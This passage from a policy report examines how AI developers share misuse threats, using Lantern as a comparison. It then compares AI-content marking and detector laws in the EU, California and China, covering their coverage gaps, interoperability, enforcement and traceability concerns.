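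These objections are much stronger against joint delays than against threat sharing, because a delay keeps a product from customers and a warning about stolen payment cards does not. The administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, and Ferguson had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines. A law or new guidelines limited to threat information would probably meet less resistance, and would cover most of what the Forum's members need to detect distillation.

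Another proposal is a government-backed exchange. Many industries already have an information sharing and analysis centre, through which companies warn one another about hacking. In July 2025, the Trump administration proposed one for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency said there was no timeline for setting it up, according to FDD.

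### Privacy, liability and mistaken bans

Even if the law allowed companies to share threat information, they would still have to decide how much information about users they should exchange. The records of a distillation campaign can contain the private messages of people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic says that in ten days Moonshot secretly forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from its own customers, who thought they were using Kimi. One of them, an engineer, revealed passwords and internal code from major Chinese companies. If Anthropic had sent the full requests to other AI companies as evidence, it would have spread this information further.

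The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has proposed that companies share hashes of prompts instead of the prompts themselves. A second provider could then recognise the same prompt without reading it. But a distiller could avoid a match by changing one word in each prompt.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if telling other members about a problem triggers a duty to report it to a regulator. It wants the law to treat ongoing exchanges separately from formal reports of serious incidents. This would encourage openness between companies, but a regulator might reasonably worry that members could discuss a danger for months without reporting it.

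A shared warning can also spread one company's mistake to others. Anthropic reversed about 40,000 of the bans it issued in the first half of 2026 after users appealed. Suppose the other five Forum members had automatically copied these bans, and each had half of the 40,000 users on its own service. This would have caused another 100,000 mistaken bans. Users would have had to appeal each one separately, to a company that might not know why Anthropic had banned them.

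Each company should investigate a warning before acting on it. Deciding independently also makes a series of bans less likely to look like a boycott. But investigations take time and staff, which small companies may lack. BSR warned that legal pressure could lead participants in Lantern to act automatically on every signal they received, or discourage them from taking part fully.

### Lantern, an exchange with a narrower purpose

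Lantern has faced many of these problems since 2023. Its members exchange "signals" about child sexual exploitation, such as links, image hashes and account details. The Tech Coalition, an industry association, runs Lantern on a system that Meta provides. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes the procedure and gives the latest yearly figures.

A company must apply, be approved and sign a legal agreement before joining. It must have staff who can investigate signals by hand and a privacy policy that tells users how it shares their information. When it finds abuse on its own service, an employee reviews the case. The company can then upload a signal with at least one standard tag describing the type of abuse. Other members check whether the signal matches anything on their services. Bans are not automatic, and members may act only if they find a violation of their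 own rules.

One case began when police contacted Meta about a man sharing abuse material. Meta investigated, reported the case to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the US, and uploaded signals to Lantern. The payments company Block used those signals to find 18 connected Cash App accounts, which it closed and reported. Microsoft found and acted against several Xbox accounts. The police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to several arrests. The Forum has published no comparable account of one company warning another and what resulted.

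| | Frontier Model Forum | Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 AI developers | 31 companies at the end of 2025, including 3 financial institutions |
| Subject | Threats to AI models, their weaknesses and dangerous abilities | Child sexual exploitation |
| Account details | Not specified publicly | Yes, 6,941 items in 2025 |
| Items shared | No figure published | 983,602 in 2025 |
| Accounts acted against | No figure published | 31,504 in 2025 |

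Lantern lets members share account details, but these made up only 0.7% of its signals in 2025, while links and hashes made up 96%. Members acted against more accounts than they shared details of, partly because one signal can expose a whole network, as it did for Block.

Lantern's totals also show that sharing many signals doesn't guarantee results. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* lists 102,082 accounts that companies acted against, more than three times the 2025 figure. Links blocked or removed fell from 135,077 to 27,646, although action against images and videos increased. Companies report these results voluntarily, and some have changed how they count them, so part of the decline may not be real. But the Tech Coalition acknowledges that members have been sharing fewer account details, and that some signals concern old activity that other companies have already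 dealt with. If the Forum published similar figures, outsiders could spot problems like these.

Companies that share child-safety signals have two advantages they lack for most AI misuse. The law already requires companies to report abuse material, and Lantern members can tag a signal with the number of their NCMEC report. Many companies also classify abuse images in these reports under a common system, and Lantern planned to align its own categories with it in 2026. A company that receives a signal therefore has a good idea of what the sender found.

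AI companies would struggle to agree on clear categories for many of their cases. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that a classifier cannot reliably identify a scientist's intentions when the same work could lead to a medicine or a weapon. Similarly, the same political post could be propaganda from a hidden state operation or one person's sincere opinion. Jailbreaks are much easier to define, as are the stolen payment cards and false identities behind many distillation campaigns, so companies could agree on categories for these first.

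Lantern has also begun to cover misuse of AI. Its members shared 5,641 AI-related signals in 2025, up from 327 the year before. Social media companies supplied all of them, and all were links, most commonly to nudify services. The Tech Coalition planned to involve more companies that offer AI products in 2026. An AI developer that banned someone for making abuse images could then warn the platforms where that person might share them.

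## Laws in the European Union and California that require marks and detectors

AI developers can choose whether to warn one another about misuse, but the EU and California now require them to mark what their models produce. The California AI Transparency Act and the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act both took effect on 2 August 2026. Both laws are meant to let the public check whether content is AI-made. But each company has to recognise only its own content, so even if every company complied, a picture editor could have dozens of detectors and not know which one to try.

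### What California requires of generators

California's law covers images, video and audio, but not text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the duties that began in August for companies whose generative AI system was publicly accessible in the state and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. They had to mark everything the system generated with a hidden disclosure that included the system's name and version, the date and a unique identifier. They also had to offer a free public detector for checking whether their system had made or altered a file. The detector had to accept uploads and links and have a programming interface for other software to use.

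The million-user threshold lasted less than two months. On 30 September, California enacted an amendment, SB 1000, which took effect immediately. The enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) applies the duties to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, so a student who puts a homemade image generator online now has the same basic duties as OpenAI.

SB 1000 also dropped the requirement that companies offer users a visible label, after the legislature found that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. Cropping, resizing and other minor edits no longer count as altering a file. Systems designed mainly to assist disabled people are exempt until 2029.

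The hidden disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" and must follow, or work with, widely recognised industry standards. No current mark clearly meets both requirements. Content Credentials are an open standard but anyone can delete them, while Google owns SynthID, which is much harder to remove. The law requires only what is technically feasible, so a company that uses both marks probably has the best case for compliance.

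The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The Act gives private individuals no right to sue. If a court counted one violation a day, a year without a detector would cost a company about $1.8 million. That could ruin a small developer but would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue. The total could be far higher if courts treated every unmarked file as a separate violation.

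### Platforms, model hosts and cameras

From 1 January 2027, California will also regulate platforms with more than two million unique monthly users. These include social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines, and messaging services that let someone write to more than 100 people at once.

A second amendment, AB 2713, was signed on 30 September. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), these platforms must look for provenance data in the content they distribute, tell users whether the data identifies the content as AI-made or as a camera recording, and let users inspect the data. As far as technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip this data from files that people upload, view or download.

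This addresses the stripping of metadata that The Washington Post found on all eight platforms it tested. LinkedIn probably could not continue to show a label while removing the metadata behind it. Since TikTok already writes credentials into downloaded files, other large platforms will struggle to argue that preserving them is infeasible.

However, AB 2713 covers only data that follows, or works with, widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Content Credentials should qualify. Google's SynthID and Meta's Content Seal are the companies' own watermarks, so platforms can probably ignore them. If so, platforms will have to look for Content Credentials, which are lost when someone takes a screenshot, but not for these watermarks, which can survive one.

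California's AB 2713 restricts only large platforms, so a person who removes a mark before posting a picture does not break it. The Governor's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) overstates the law by listing "Prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark" among the new protections, apparently in reference to AB 2713.

Starting in January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bil No. 853* (2025) also prohibits sites that offer AI models for download from knowingly making available a generative AI system that fails to add the hidden disclosures. Cameras, phones and voice recorders that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California from 2028 must by default embed a record of the device and the time, as far as this is feasible and fits widely adopted standards. This could greatly increase the number of real photographs with a camera credential,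 though people will take years to replace their old phones.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also covers text and has no user threshold. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-made audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-made. According to the European Commission, the marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

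Article 50(4) separately requires "deployers", people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, to visibly label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. A platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer, according to Reed Smith (2026), so Article 50 does not require it to preserve and display marks, as California law does.

In the EU, systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to mark their output from launch. An amending law called the AI Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December, so the duty has applied to many well-known generators only since then. Providers don't have to mark content they made available before August.

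Providers also don't have to mark everything their systems produce. Reed Smith reports that the Commission's final guidelines, published on 20 July, exclude translations, source code, short outputs and material that passes only between machines. An unmarked translation is therefore not evidence that a provider has broken the law. Anthropic does more than the guidelines require when its text watermark marks a press release that Claude has translated.

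National authorities enforce Article 50. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% would be €300 million, more than 160 times the penalties for a year of daily violations in California.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Content to mark | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio, text |
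| User threshold for providers | One million a month until 30 September 2026; none since | None |
| Duty to let people check | A free public tool | Output must be detectable; a voluntary code adds a detector that is free in principle |
| Platforms | Must show and preserve standard provenance data from 2027 | No such duty under Article 50 |
| Penalties | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

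### Models that people download

The two laws treat downloadable models differently. In the EU, an open-source AI system must follow Article 50 like any other. But the Commission's guidelines exclude open-source components that aren't complete AI systems by themselves, such as a model, data or software. A developer that publishes only the weights of an image model would therefore probably have no duty to mark the images people make with it. A company that builds an image app from those weights and offers it in the EU would have to mark the app's images.

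This puts the duty on the company that can carry it out. But when someone runs the weights on a private computer and posts the pictures anonymously, nobody has an effective duty. That person might still have to label a deepfake if the use is professional, but a propagandist is unlikely to comply.

California's law goes further by also covering websites that distribute source code or model weights. That should include Hugging Face, where Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro. For image, video and audio models, such a site may have to ask developers whether their systems add the required disclosures, and remove any systems it knows do not.

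The law's effect depends heavily on what a site "knowingly" makes available. The law does not specify whether an image model counts as adding the disclosures if its developer publishes it with marking software that a user can delete in a minute. If such a model counts, sites could comply without preventing anyone from making unmarked pictures. The penalty may also be mild, because the clause that counts each day as a separate violation covers providers, platforms and camera makers but does not mention model hosts.

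SB 1000 also covers licensees, the people or companies permitted to use someone else's AI system. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. The licensee then has 96 hours from receiving a warning to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the provider receives no report, or learns that the licensee has neither fixed the system nor stopped using it, the provider must inform the attorney general.

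This could work well when a company licenses a model to a few business customers. It will rarely work for a public download, because the developer may not know who the users are and the law doesn't require monitoring.

### A duty to recognise only one's own content

A transparency law can leave the coverage gap in place, as California's detector rule does. Each company's tool has to let people check whether a file came from that company's AI system, but it doesn't have to recognise content from other companies' systems. The rule was designed this way from the start. In 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described a tool that would let a person "query the covered provider" about content from that provider's own system.

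There are good reasons to limit each company's duty to its own output. If the law held each company responsible for detecting everyone's output, companies would have to share their secret keys or rely on less reliable AI-content classifiers. It would also be unfair to fine one company because another had changed its watermark.

But a detector for one company's content gives little information about a picture of unknown origin. Suppose half of all pictures are AI-made and one company made a tenth of those. Even if its detector never makes a mistake, a clean result lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 50% to only 47%.

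The editor can try more detectors. If an AI-made picture carries a mark from one of 13 companies, each equally likely, the editor will need an average of seven checks to identify it. For a real photograph, the editor will have to run all 13 checks and still can't rule out a generator that leaves no mark.

California made this search longer when it removed the million-user threshold. Small companies must now mark their output too, which should reduce the number of unmarked pictures, but each one may also introduce another mark and another website that an editor has to know about.

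SB 1000 makes it easier for companies to share a detector by letting them direct users to another organisation's tool, provided that it complies with the law, can read the company's marks and is easy to find from the generator. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Google could in principle all point users to Google's SynthID portal, but the portal might first need to change. The law bars companies from demanding more personal information than is strictly necessary, but Google requires users to sign in. The tool must also work with other software, but Google's terms ban automated bulk checking. The law allows reasonable limits to prevent misuse, and Google could argue that these restrictions qualify.

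California's law allows companies to share a detector but does not require it. A company can keep its own, even if no editors use it.

### The test of thirteen companies

Many companies did not have even their own detector when Indicator and WITNESS, the human rights group, looked for them after the laws took effect. They chose 13 companies that met California's million-user threshold, which was still in force:

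- Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- Adobe, Midjourney, Mistral and Grok's developer xAI
- HeyGen and Synthesia, which make AI avatars
- ElevenLabs and Suno, which generate audio
- TikTok, which has AI tools in its app

Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests. They left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or videos. Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector, which seemed to violate the law. Only one of the companies with a dedicated detector had a tool that correctly identified all the images its own AI had generated.

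The missing detectors are the more serious finding. All 13 companies were large enough to fall under the August rules, which California had postponed by seven months to give them time. SB 1000 now expressly allows companies to point users to another organisation's tool, which may make it easier for some of the seven companies to comply. That would help the public only if the other tool can read those companies' marks.

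The results for the detectors that did exist need more caution. A detector could have fallen short of a perfect score by missing one image or most of them. A perfect score doesn't prove much either. If Indicator and WITNESS divided the 243 tests evenly among six detectors, each was tested on about 40 files. A detector that misses 7% of files would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 40 right.

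Even so, a company's own output should be the easiest for its detector to recognise, because the company knows which mark it added and its engineers can test the tool on as many examples as they like. Yet an editor who gets a clean result from one of these tools can't be sure that the picture didn't come from that company.

### How the EU code would connect the detectors

The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content includes a plan for making separate detectors work together. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with Article 50. In July, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate for this purpose.

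According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code requires providers to add at least two kinds of machine-readable mark to most images, video and audio, because no single technique is good enough. These are usually signed metadata and a watermark. Providers must also offer a detector for their own content, in principle free of charge.

Media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers and authorities always get free, unlimited access to detectors. This could remove one of the main obstacles to measuring AI content on platforms, because a researcher could check a large random sample of posts instead of a few dozen. Google signed the code, but its public portal has a daily limit, so it may need a separate service for these groups.

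The code goes beyond California's law in requiring signatories to make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. Signed metadata already has a common standard, so the deadline concerns watermarks. The aim is to let people check a file without trying every provider's detector in turn. A company can choose any of four routes:

- a common programming interface that sends a query to the right detector
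- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that names the detector to use
- a shared detector, run by a group of signatories and open to other companies
- another solution that works comparably well

### One picture, four routes

Suppose a newspaper receives a picture of a flooded railway station through a messaging app. Someone made it with Meta's image generator, and it still carries Meta's watermark, but the app has removed the metadata. The editor knows none of this and today might try Google's portal, find nothing and publish the picture.

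With a common interface, the editor uploads the picture once, and the newspaper's software sends a query in a standard format. It is hard to decide which detector should receive the query, because nothing visible in the picture points to Meta. The service may have to send the picture to every company, which saves the editor's time but doesn't reduce the computing required. A platform that checked 10 million uploads a day with 20 detectors would need 200 million checks a day. Every company might also see the newspaper's unpublished picture, and each extra detector could add false alarms.

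With a signpost, the newspaper's software reads a small public mark that points to Meta. It then sends the picture to Meta's detector, which looks for the secret watermark. This takes one query and shows the picture to only one company.

Anyone can read the signpost, so an attacker can easily test whether an attempt to remove it has worked. Suppose that out of 100 shared pictures, 95 keep a readable secret watermark, but only 80 of those also keep the signpost. The software can identify those 80 with one query each, but it would miss the other 15 unless it tried every detector. Forging a signpost would do less damage than removing one, because Meta's detector would find no secret watermark to confirm it.

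An earlier draft of the code required a publicly readable watermark in all audio, images and video. The final version made it one option among several. Companies therefore do not have to add a mark that may be easy to remove, but software checking for the mark may not find one.

With a shared detector, the editor uploads the picture to one site that checks for the watermarks of all member companies. It finds Meta's mark if Meta has joined. The site could hold every member's detector, or the members could agree on one watermark. Holding all the detectors in one place would make the site an attractive target for hackers, but no single competitor would control it.

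As an equivalent solution, companies could instead adopt a watermark that an existing tool can read. If Meta switched to SynthID and Google added Meta to its portal, the editor would find the mark on the first check. Google's portal might already count as an equivalent solution for some of its partners, but authorities would have to decide whether a tool that cannot read the marks of Meta and other signatories is interoperable enough.

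Because the code is flexible, Google could rely on its portal, Meta could add signposts and Mistral could join a common interface. All three might comply, yet an editor would still have to check a picture in three ways. This would be much better than trying dozens of websites, because software could combine the three checks. But the code doesn't make anyone responsible for building and updating that software.

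### Who signed, and who did not

According to the European Commission (2026), 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by 18 November 2026. The section for those who publish AI content had 219 signatories, and 56 organisations had signed both.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI content the code covers. The 103 signatories include Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, which each count as much as OpenAI. Some signatories sell detection tools and don't run a large generator. Coverage depends more on whether the companies whose tools make most AI images, videos and audio have signed.

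Of the 13 companies that Indicator and WITNESS examined, six have signed: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Adobe, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Midjourney, Suno, TikTok and xAI have not. TikTok offers a detector, so this group differs from the seven companies without one. Amazon, Apple, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also not on the list of signatories.

A company can mark its content without signing. Adobe and TikTok support Content Credentials, and ElevenLabs uses SynthID, so their not signing may make little difference to whether an editor can find a mark. xAI's absence is more worrying because of Grok's record, and so is Midjourney's, because many people use it to make images.

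Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey Article 50. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that they must show by other means that their marking works. They may have to compare their methods with the code's, and they can expect more requests for information. According to Reed Smith, authorities may reduce a company's fine if it followed the code. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance, and a company can withdraw its signature.

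It is less clear whether non-signatories have to meet the February deadline. The date appears in the code, while the Act only requires marks to be interoperable as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says it creates no obligations beyond the Act. On that view, Midjourney must also make its marks interoperable, but it could argue that its own method is good enough or that a common solution isn't feasible yet. National authorities would have to judge each case and might reach different conclusions.

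If Midjourney did not sign the code, a shared detector run only by signatories might find no mark in its pictures, even if the marks were perfectly readable. The detector could have missed the flooded-station picture, for example, if someone had made it with Midjourney instead of Meta's generator. The code lets non-signatories join such a detector, so the organisers could still invite Midjourney.

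### Cost, missing benchmarks and enforcement

Cost is a problem mainly for small developers. Morgan Lewis predicted that California's rules would have significant operational, technical and contractual effects when the million-user threshold still exempted small companies. Since September, even a developer with 500 users has needed a free verification tool, a programming interface for it and a way to collect feedback. Directing users to a shared tool could reduce this burden considerably, if a suitable one accepts the developer's marks.

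The EU code is more gradual. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee when one person makes an unusually large number of requests and the detector is expensive to run, but it still has to build the detector. A small company could avoid much of that work by adopting an existing watermark, which would also give everyone else one fewer detector to consult.

The lack of common benchmarks is a stronger objection, and it affects large companies too. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the code asks for effective and robust marks before anyone has agreed on how to measure either quality. According to PLMJ's *Informative Note*, companies will use their own tests until the EU's AI Office approves shared ones.

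A company can choose tests that its watermark passes. Judging by Reuters' results, Meta's detector could look perfect or poor depending on whether the test included heavy cropping. A common benchmark would have to specify the edits a mark must survive, the share of marked files a detector must find, and the highest acceptable false alarm rate. Without a limit on false alarms, a company could improve its detection rate by flagging more pictures, including real ones.

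If lawmakers had waited for benchmarks before requiring any marks, companies would have had less reason to build detectors, and researchers would have had fewer to compare. But until the benchmarks exist, an authority will struggle to prove that a weak watermark breaks the law, though obvious violations, such as a generator that adds no mark at all, will be easier to prove.

Garina also considers enforcement highly uncertain, because much depends on how national authorities interpret the rules. One part of California's law is easier to enforce, because an official can quickly check whether a company has a public detector. It is much harder to prove that a platform "knowingly" stripped a credential, or that a company could feasibly have made its watermark more durable.

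Outsiders can help with this even though they cannot sue under California's law. Indicator and WITNESS identified seven apparent violations by looking for the tools and trying them. In the EU, researchers who get the unlimited access that signatories have promised could run every detector on the same edited files and publish the results without waiting for the AI Office to agree on an official test.

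## China's labelling duties for generators and platforms

In China, platforms must check uploaded files for a common AI label, whichever company's model made them. The measures requiring this took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU and Californian rules. Four authorities, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them with the notice 国家互联网信息办公室's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025). A mandatory technical standard, 国家标准化管理委员会's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), took effect the same day and specifies the labels. Such standards have almost the force of law, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

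### A visible label and a line of metadata

Generators must add a visible label to content that could confuse or mislead the public. An image must have text at an edge or corner stating that AI generated or synthesised it, and the text's height must be at least 5% of the image's shortest side. A video must show such text at the start for at least two seconds. Text can carry a small "AI" symbol, and audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, Morse code for "AI".

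The hidden label is compulsory whether or not the content could mislead anyone. It is a short text in a file metadata field marked "AIGC", for AI-generated content.

| Entry | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-made, 2 if it may be, 3 if a platform suspects it |
| ContentProducer | The name or code of the provider |
| ProduceID | The provider's unique number for the item |
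| ContentPropagator | The name or code of the platform |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the item |
| Two reserved entries | Optional security information, such as a digital signature |

Because the signature is optional, this field is weaker evidence than a Content Credential. Someone could write a "1" into the metadata of a real photograph and enter any company as the provider. The measures forbid forging, altering, hiding or maliciously deleting labels, or supplying tools for doing so, but a platform cannot recognise a forgery from an unsigned field alone.

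Officials chose metadata over watermarks mainly because it places less of a burden on websites. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates a February 2026 article by Yu Yonghe, who runs the regulator's network technology bureau. Yu acknowledges that watermarks are more robust, but writes that they would demand too much of the many small and medium-sized websites. The measures therefore encourage watermarks but don't require them. To save platforms storage and processing, each file carries a record of only the latest platform it passed through.

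### The platform's decision about one video

Suppose someone uploads an AI-made video to Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The platform's software looks for the AIGC field. If the field is missing, the platform relies on the uploader's declaration. If the uploader has declared nothing, the platform relies on any signs of AI it has found itself.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers | Label value |
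|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the video as AI-made | The video is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but a declaration by the uploader | The video may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible AI label or other traces of generation | The video is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | Nothing | None |

In the first three cases, the platform also writes its own name and a number for the video into the metadata. If a viewer downloads the video and posts it elsewhere with that metadata intact, the next platform can read the result.

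An honest uploader's declaration leads to a weaker notice than metadata does, presumably because the platform cannot verify it.

The third case depends on how thoroughly a platform checks for AI content. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an Oxford China Policy Lab study of the first ten months, describes detection as a duty, but Yu writes that the system does not make it mandatory. The measures prescribe what a platform must do once it has detected traces, but neither they nor the standard sets a minimum share of AI content that it must find. A platform with a poor classifier therefore has fewer videos to label.

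Suppose that 60 of 100 AI-made videos have readable metadata, the uploaders of another 20 declare them as AI-made, and the platform detects half of the remaining 20. Ten videos go unlabelled. Now suppose that all 100 uploaders want to deceive people, so they strip the metadata and declare nothing. The platform has to rely on detection alone, and if it still detects half, 50 videos go unlabelled.

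### One format instead of many detectors

EU and Californian law make each provider responsible for recognising only its own content, so a platform may have to run many detectors on every upload. A common metadata field lets the platform find the provider's name by reading each file once. A new generator doesn't require a new detector, and no company has to share a secret key. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content* describes a further guide specifying one way to store the field in JPEG, PNG, WebP and other image files. Such detailed agreement could prevent the mismatches that stopped LinkedIn and Pinterest from reading some companies' labels.

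Platforms also run the check where people see the content. A public detector helps only people who already doubt a picture and know where to take it, while a platform's notice reaches everyone who sees the post. The declaration and the search for traces extend the check to content from generators that add no label.

Before listing an app, an app store must ask whether the app generates AI content and, if so, check the developer's labelling documents. This can keep out apps whose developers neglect labelling, but it has no effect on websites or on models that people download directly.

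### Large totals and few measurements

Yu reports that in the first four months, major providers such as DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao labelled more than 150 billion items, and major platforms added notices to more than 220 million. The first number is larger partly because it includes text, and most chatbot text is never posted. Neither total shows what share of AI content on platforms is labelled. In a survey by the secretariat of the committee responsible for the standards, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels after a month, and 60% found them effective as a warning. The survey covered people's impressions of the labels they saw, so it doesn't show how much AI content was unlabelled.

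The regulator has also run several enforcement campaigns. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* covers one from February 2026. 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) gives the results of a two-stage campaign that began in April. 新华网's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026) reports on a drive to label short videos.

| Campaign | Target | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
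|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Illicit AI content, including unlabelled fakes | Over 540,000 | Over 13,000 |
| From April, first stage | AI misuse of many kinds | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| Second stage, to 2 September | AI fakes, impersonation, violent content, harm to minors | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |
| May to July | Short videos with missing or wrong labels of any kind | Over 241,000 | Over 21,000 |

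The two largest campaigns offer little evidence about labelling, because most of the offences they cover would still be offences if the content were labelled. The short-video drive is more relevant. During it, platforms also corrected or added labels 1.275 million times, or about 21,000 times a day. OCPL puts video uploads across the Chinese internet at more than 130 million a day, so there was roughly one correction for every 6,000 uploads. The low ratio could mean that most videos needed no correction or that platforms missed most errors.

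Under the drive, platforms must also make people choose one of six labels before publishing a short video: fictional, AI-generated, marketing, reposted, personal opinion or "no label needed". For 央视新闻's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026), the state broadcaster's reporters tried 12 platforms. Ten had the compulsory menu, while the shopping site JD and Baidu's publishing service Baijiahao let the reporters post without it. The test showed whether platforms had the menu, but an uploader can still pick "no label needed" for a fake video.

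Outside observers kept finding unlabelled AI videos. In February, ChinaTalk found many, including invented ancient towns and real landscapes with AI-made skies. In early June, OCPL found many clearly AI-made videos without labels on WeChat's video channels and on Rednote (Xiaohongshu), a social network. Neither took a random sample or posted files of known origin, so their findings give no rate to compare with the 61% that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured on Western platforms and TikTok. They do show that after nine months of compulsory labelling, a missing label was still not a reliable sign that a video was real.

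Competition may be part of the reason. ChinaTalk argues that no platform wants to be the strictest while its rivals let content circulate freely. Rednote has a different incentive, since automated accounts threaten the human contact it offers. It reported more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct from January to April 2026, including over 800,000 AI-run accounts and nearly 150,000 fake posts.

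### What escapes the labels

Foreign generators don't have to write the AIGC field. ChinaTalk found that clips from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo were popular on Chinese social media, partly because Chinese models tend to avoid subversive material. A Chinese platform could look for these companies' marks and treat them as traces of generation, but it would again need separate detectors.

Someone who runs an open-weight model privately is not providing an online service, so the duties of a generator don't apply to them. They still have to declare AI content when they post it. If they don't, the platform has only its classifier to identify the content as AI-generated.

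Metadata from a compliant generator is also easily lost, for instance when someone takes a screenshot. OCPL found tools on GitHub and the shopping site Taobao for removing the visible labels, despite the ban on supplying them. Some AI companies' watermark-removal features also removed the visible labels from those companies' own images.

Users can also legally get content without a visible label. A provider may supply it on request if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps a record of the recipient for at least six months. ByteDance's image and video generator Dreamina offers such content as a benefit to paying subscribers. The metadata must stay in the file, so a platform can still identify an unaltered upload as AI-generated.

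Text is the hardest type of content to label. The regulator does not require a hidden label within text because of the technical difficulty and cost. When someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a post, no file goes with it, so there is no metadata, and the person posting can easily delete the words "AI-generated".

### Chinese providers and content abroad

Chinese providers do not always apply the same marks abroad as at home. According to OCPL, the overseas version of ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 produced videos without a visible watermark by default. This did not break China's rules on synthetic media (国家互联网信息办公室, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022), which apply only to services provided within mainland China. But people in China could reach the overseas version through a VPN and post its videos at home.

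OCPL described Seedance before the EU and Californian duties began in August 2026. ByteDance must now mark Seedance's output where those laws apply, though it can use a different format. TikTok, which ByteDance founded, already writes Content Credentials.

Platforms outside China may not recognise a file as AI-generated even if its AIGC field is intact. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* says that Meta, Apple, Pinterest and Google identify AI images by a different metadata property, Digital Source Type. A platform that reads only that property would miss an image labelled in China unless the generator had filled in Digital Source Type as well as the AIGC field. There is no technical barrier to writing both, and it would take far less work than adding a second watermark.

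### Tracing a file back to a person

The regulator says it wants to help people recognise false information and to reduce the abuse of AI at a reasonable cost. It wants the labels to show what content is AI-made, who generated it and where it came from. Yu adds that the labels help courts identify forged evidence and shops detect fake pictures in refund claims.

A viewer needs only the first of these answers, and perhaps the provider's name. Each item's unique number makes tracing possible. The number does not contain the user's name, but according to OCPL, providers must keep logs of everything they produce. Police could give the provider the number from a file, ask which account generated the file, and then identify the account's owner. The measures also direct providers to share labelling information to help fight crime.

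This probably adds little to what the authorities can already find out about ordinary posts, because Chinese platforms verify their users' real names. In August 2026, police announced that they had caught a man surnamed Xue who had posted an AI-made car crash on Douyin, and they could have traced him through his account alone. His is one of several such cases in Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026).

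The number matters more when one person makes the content and another posts it. Suppose a woman uses a Chinese chatbot to make a satirical picture of an official and sends it to a friend, and a stranger later posts it. The platform knows only who posted the picture, but the number could lead to the woman who made it. Taking a screenshot would remove the number, so people who don't know about it are most at risk.

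The state could use the same record to identify a fraudster or a satirist, so much depends on what it punishes. In June 2026, 香港中通社 reported penalties for accounts that had used AI to invent stories about soldiers' families, and for others that had made spoof videos of the defence ministry's spokesman. The spoofs were said to have damaged the military's image, which a label would not have changed. ChinaTalk found that AI clips mocking foreign rivals circulated without much trouble. China's censorship is much older than these labels, and none of these reports shows that police used an item's number to find a critic. But a country that copied the whole system would give its police the means to do that. It could avoid much of this risk by requiring a signed statement that a file is AI-made, without a number for each item.

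### People whose own work gets the label

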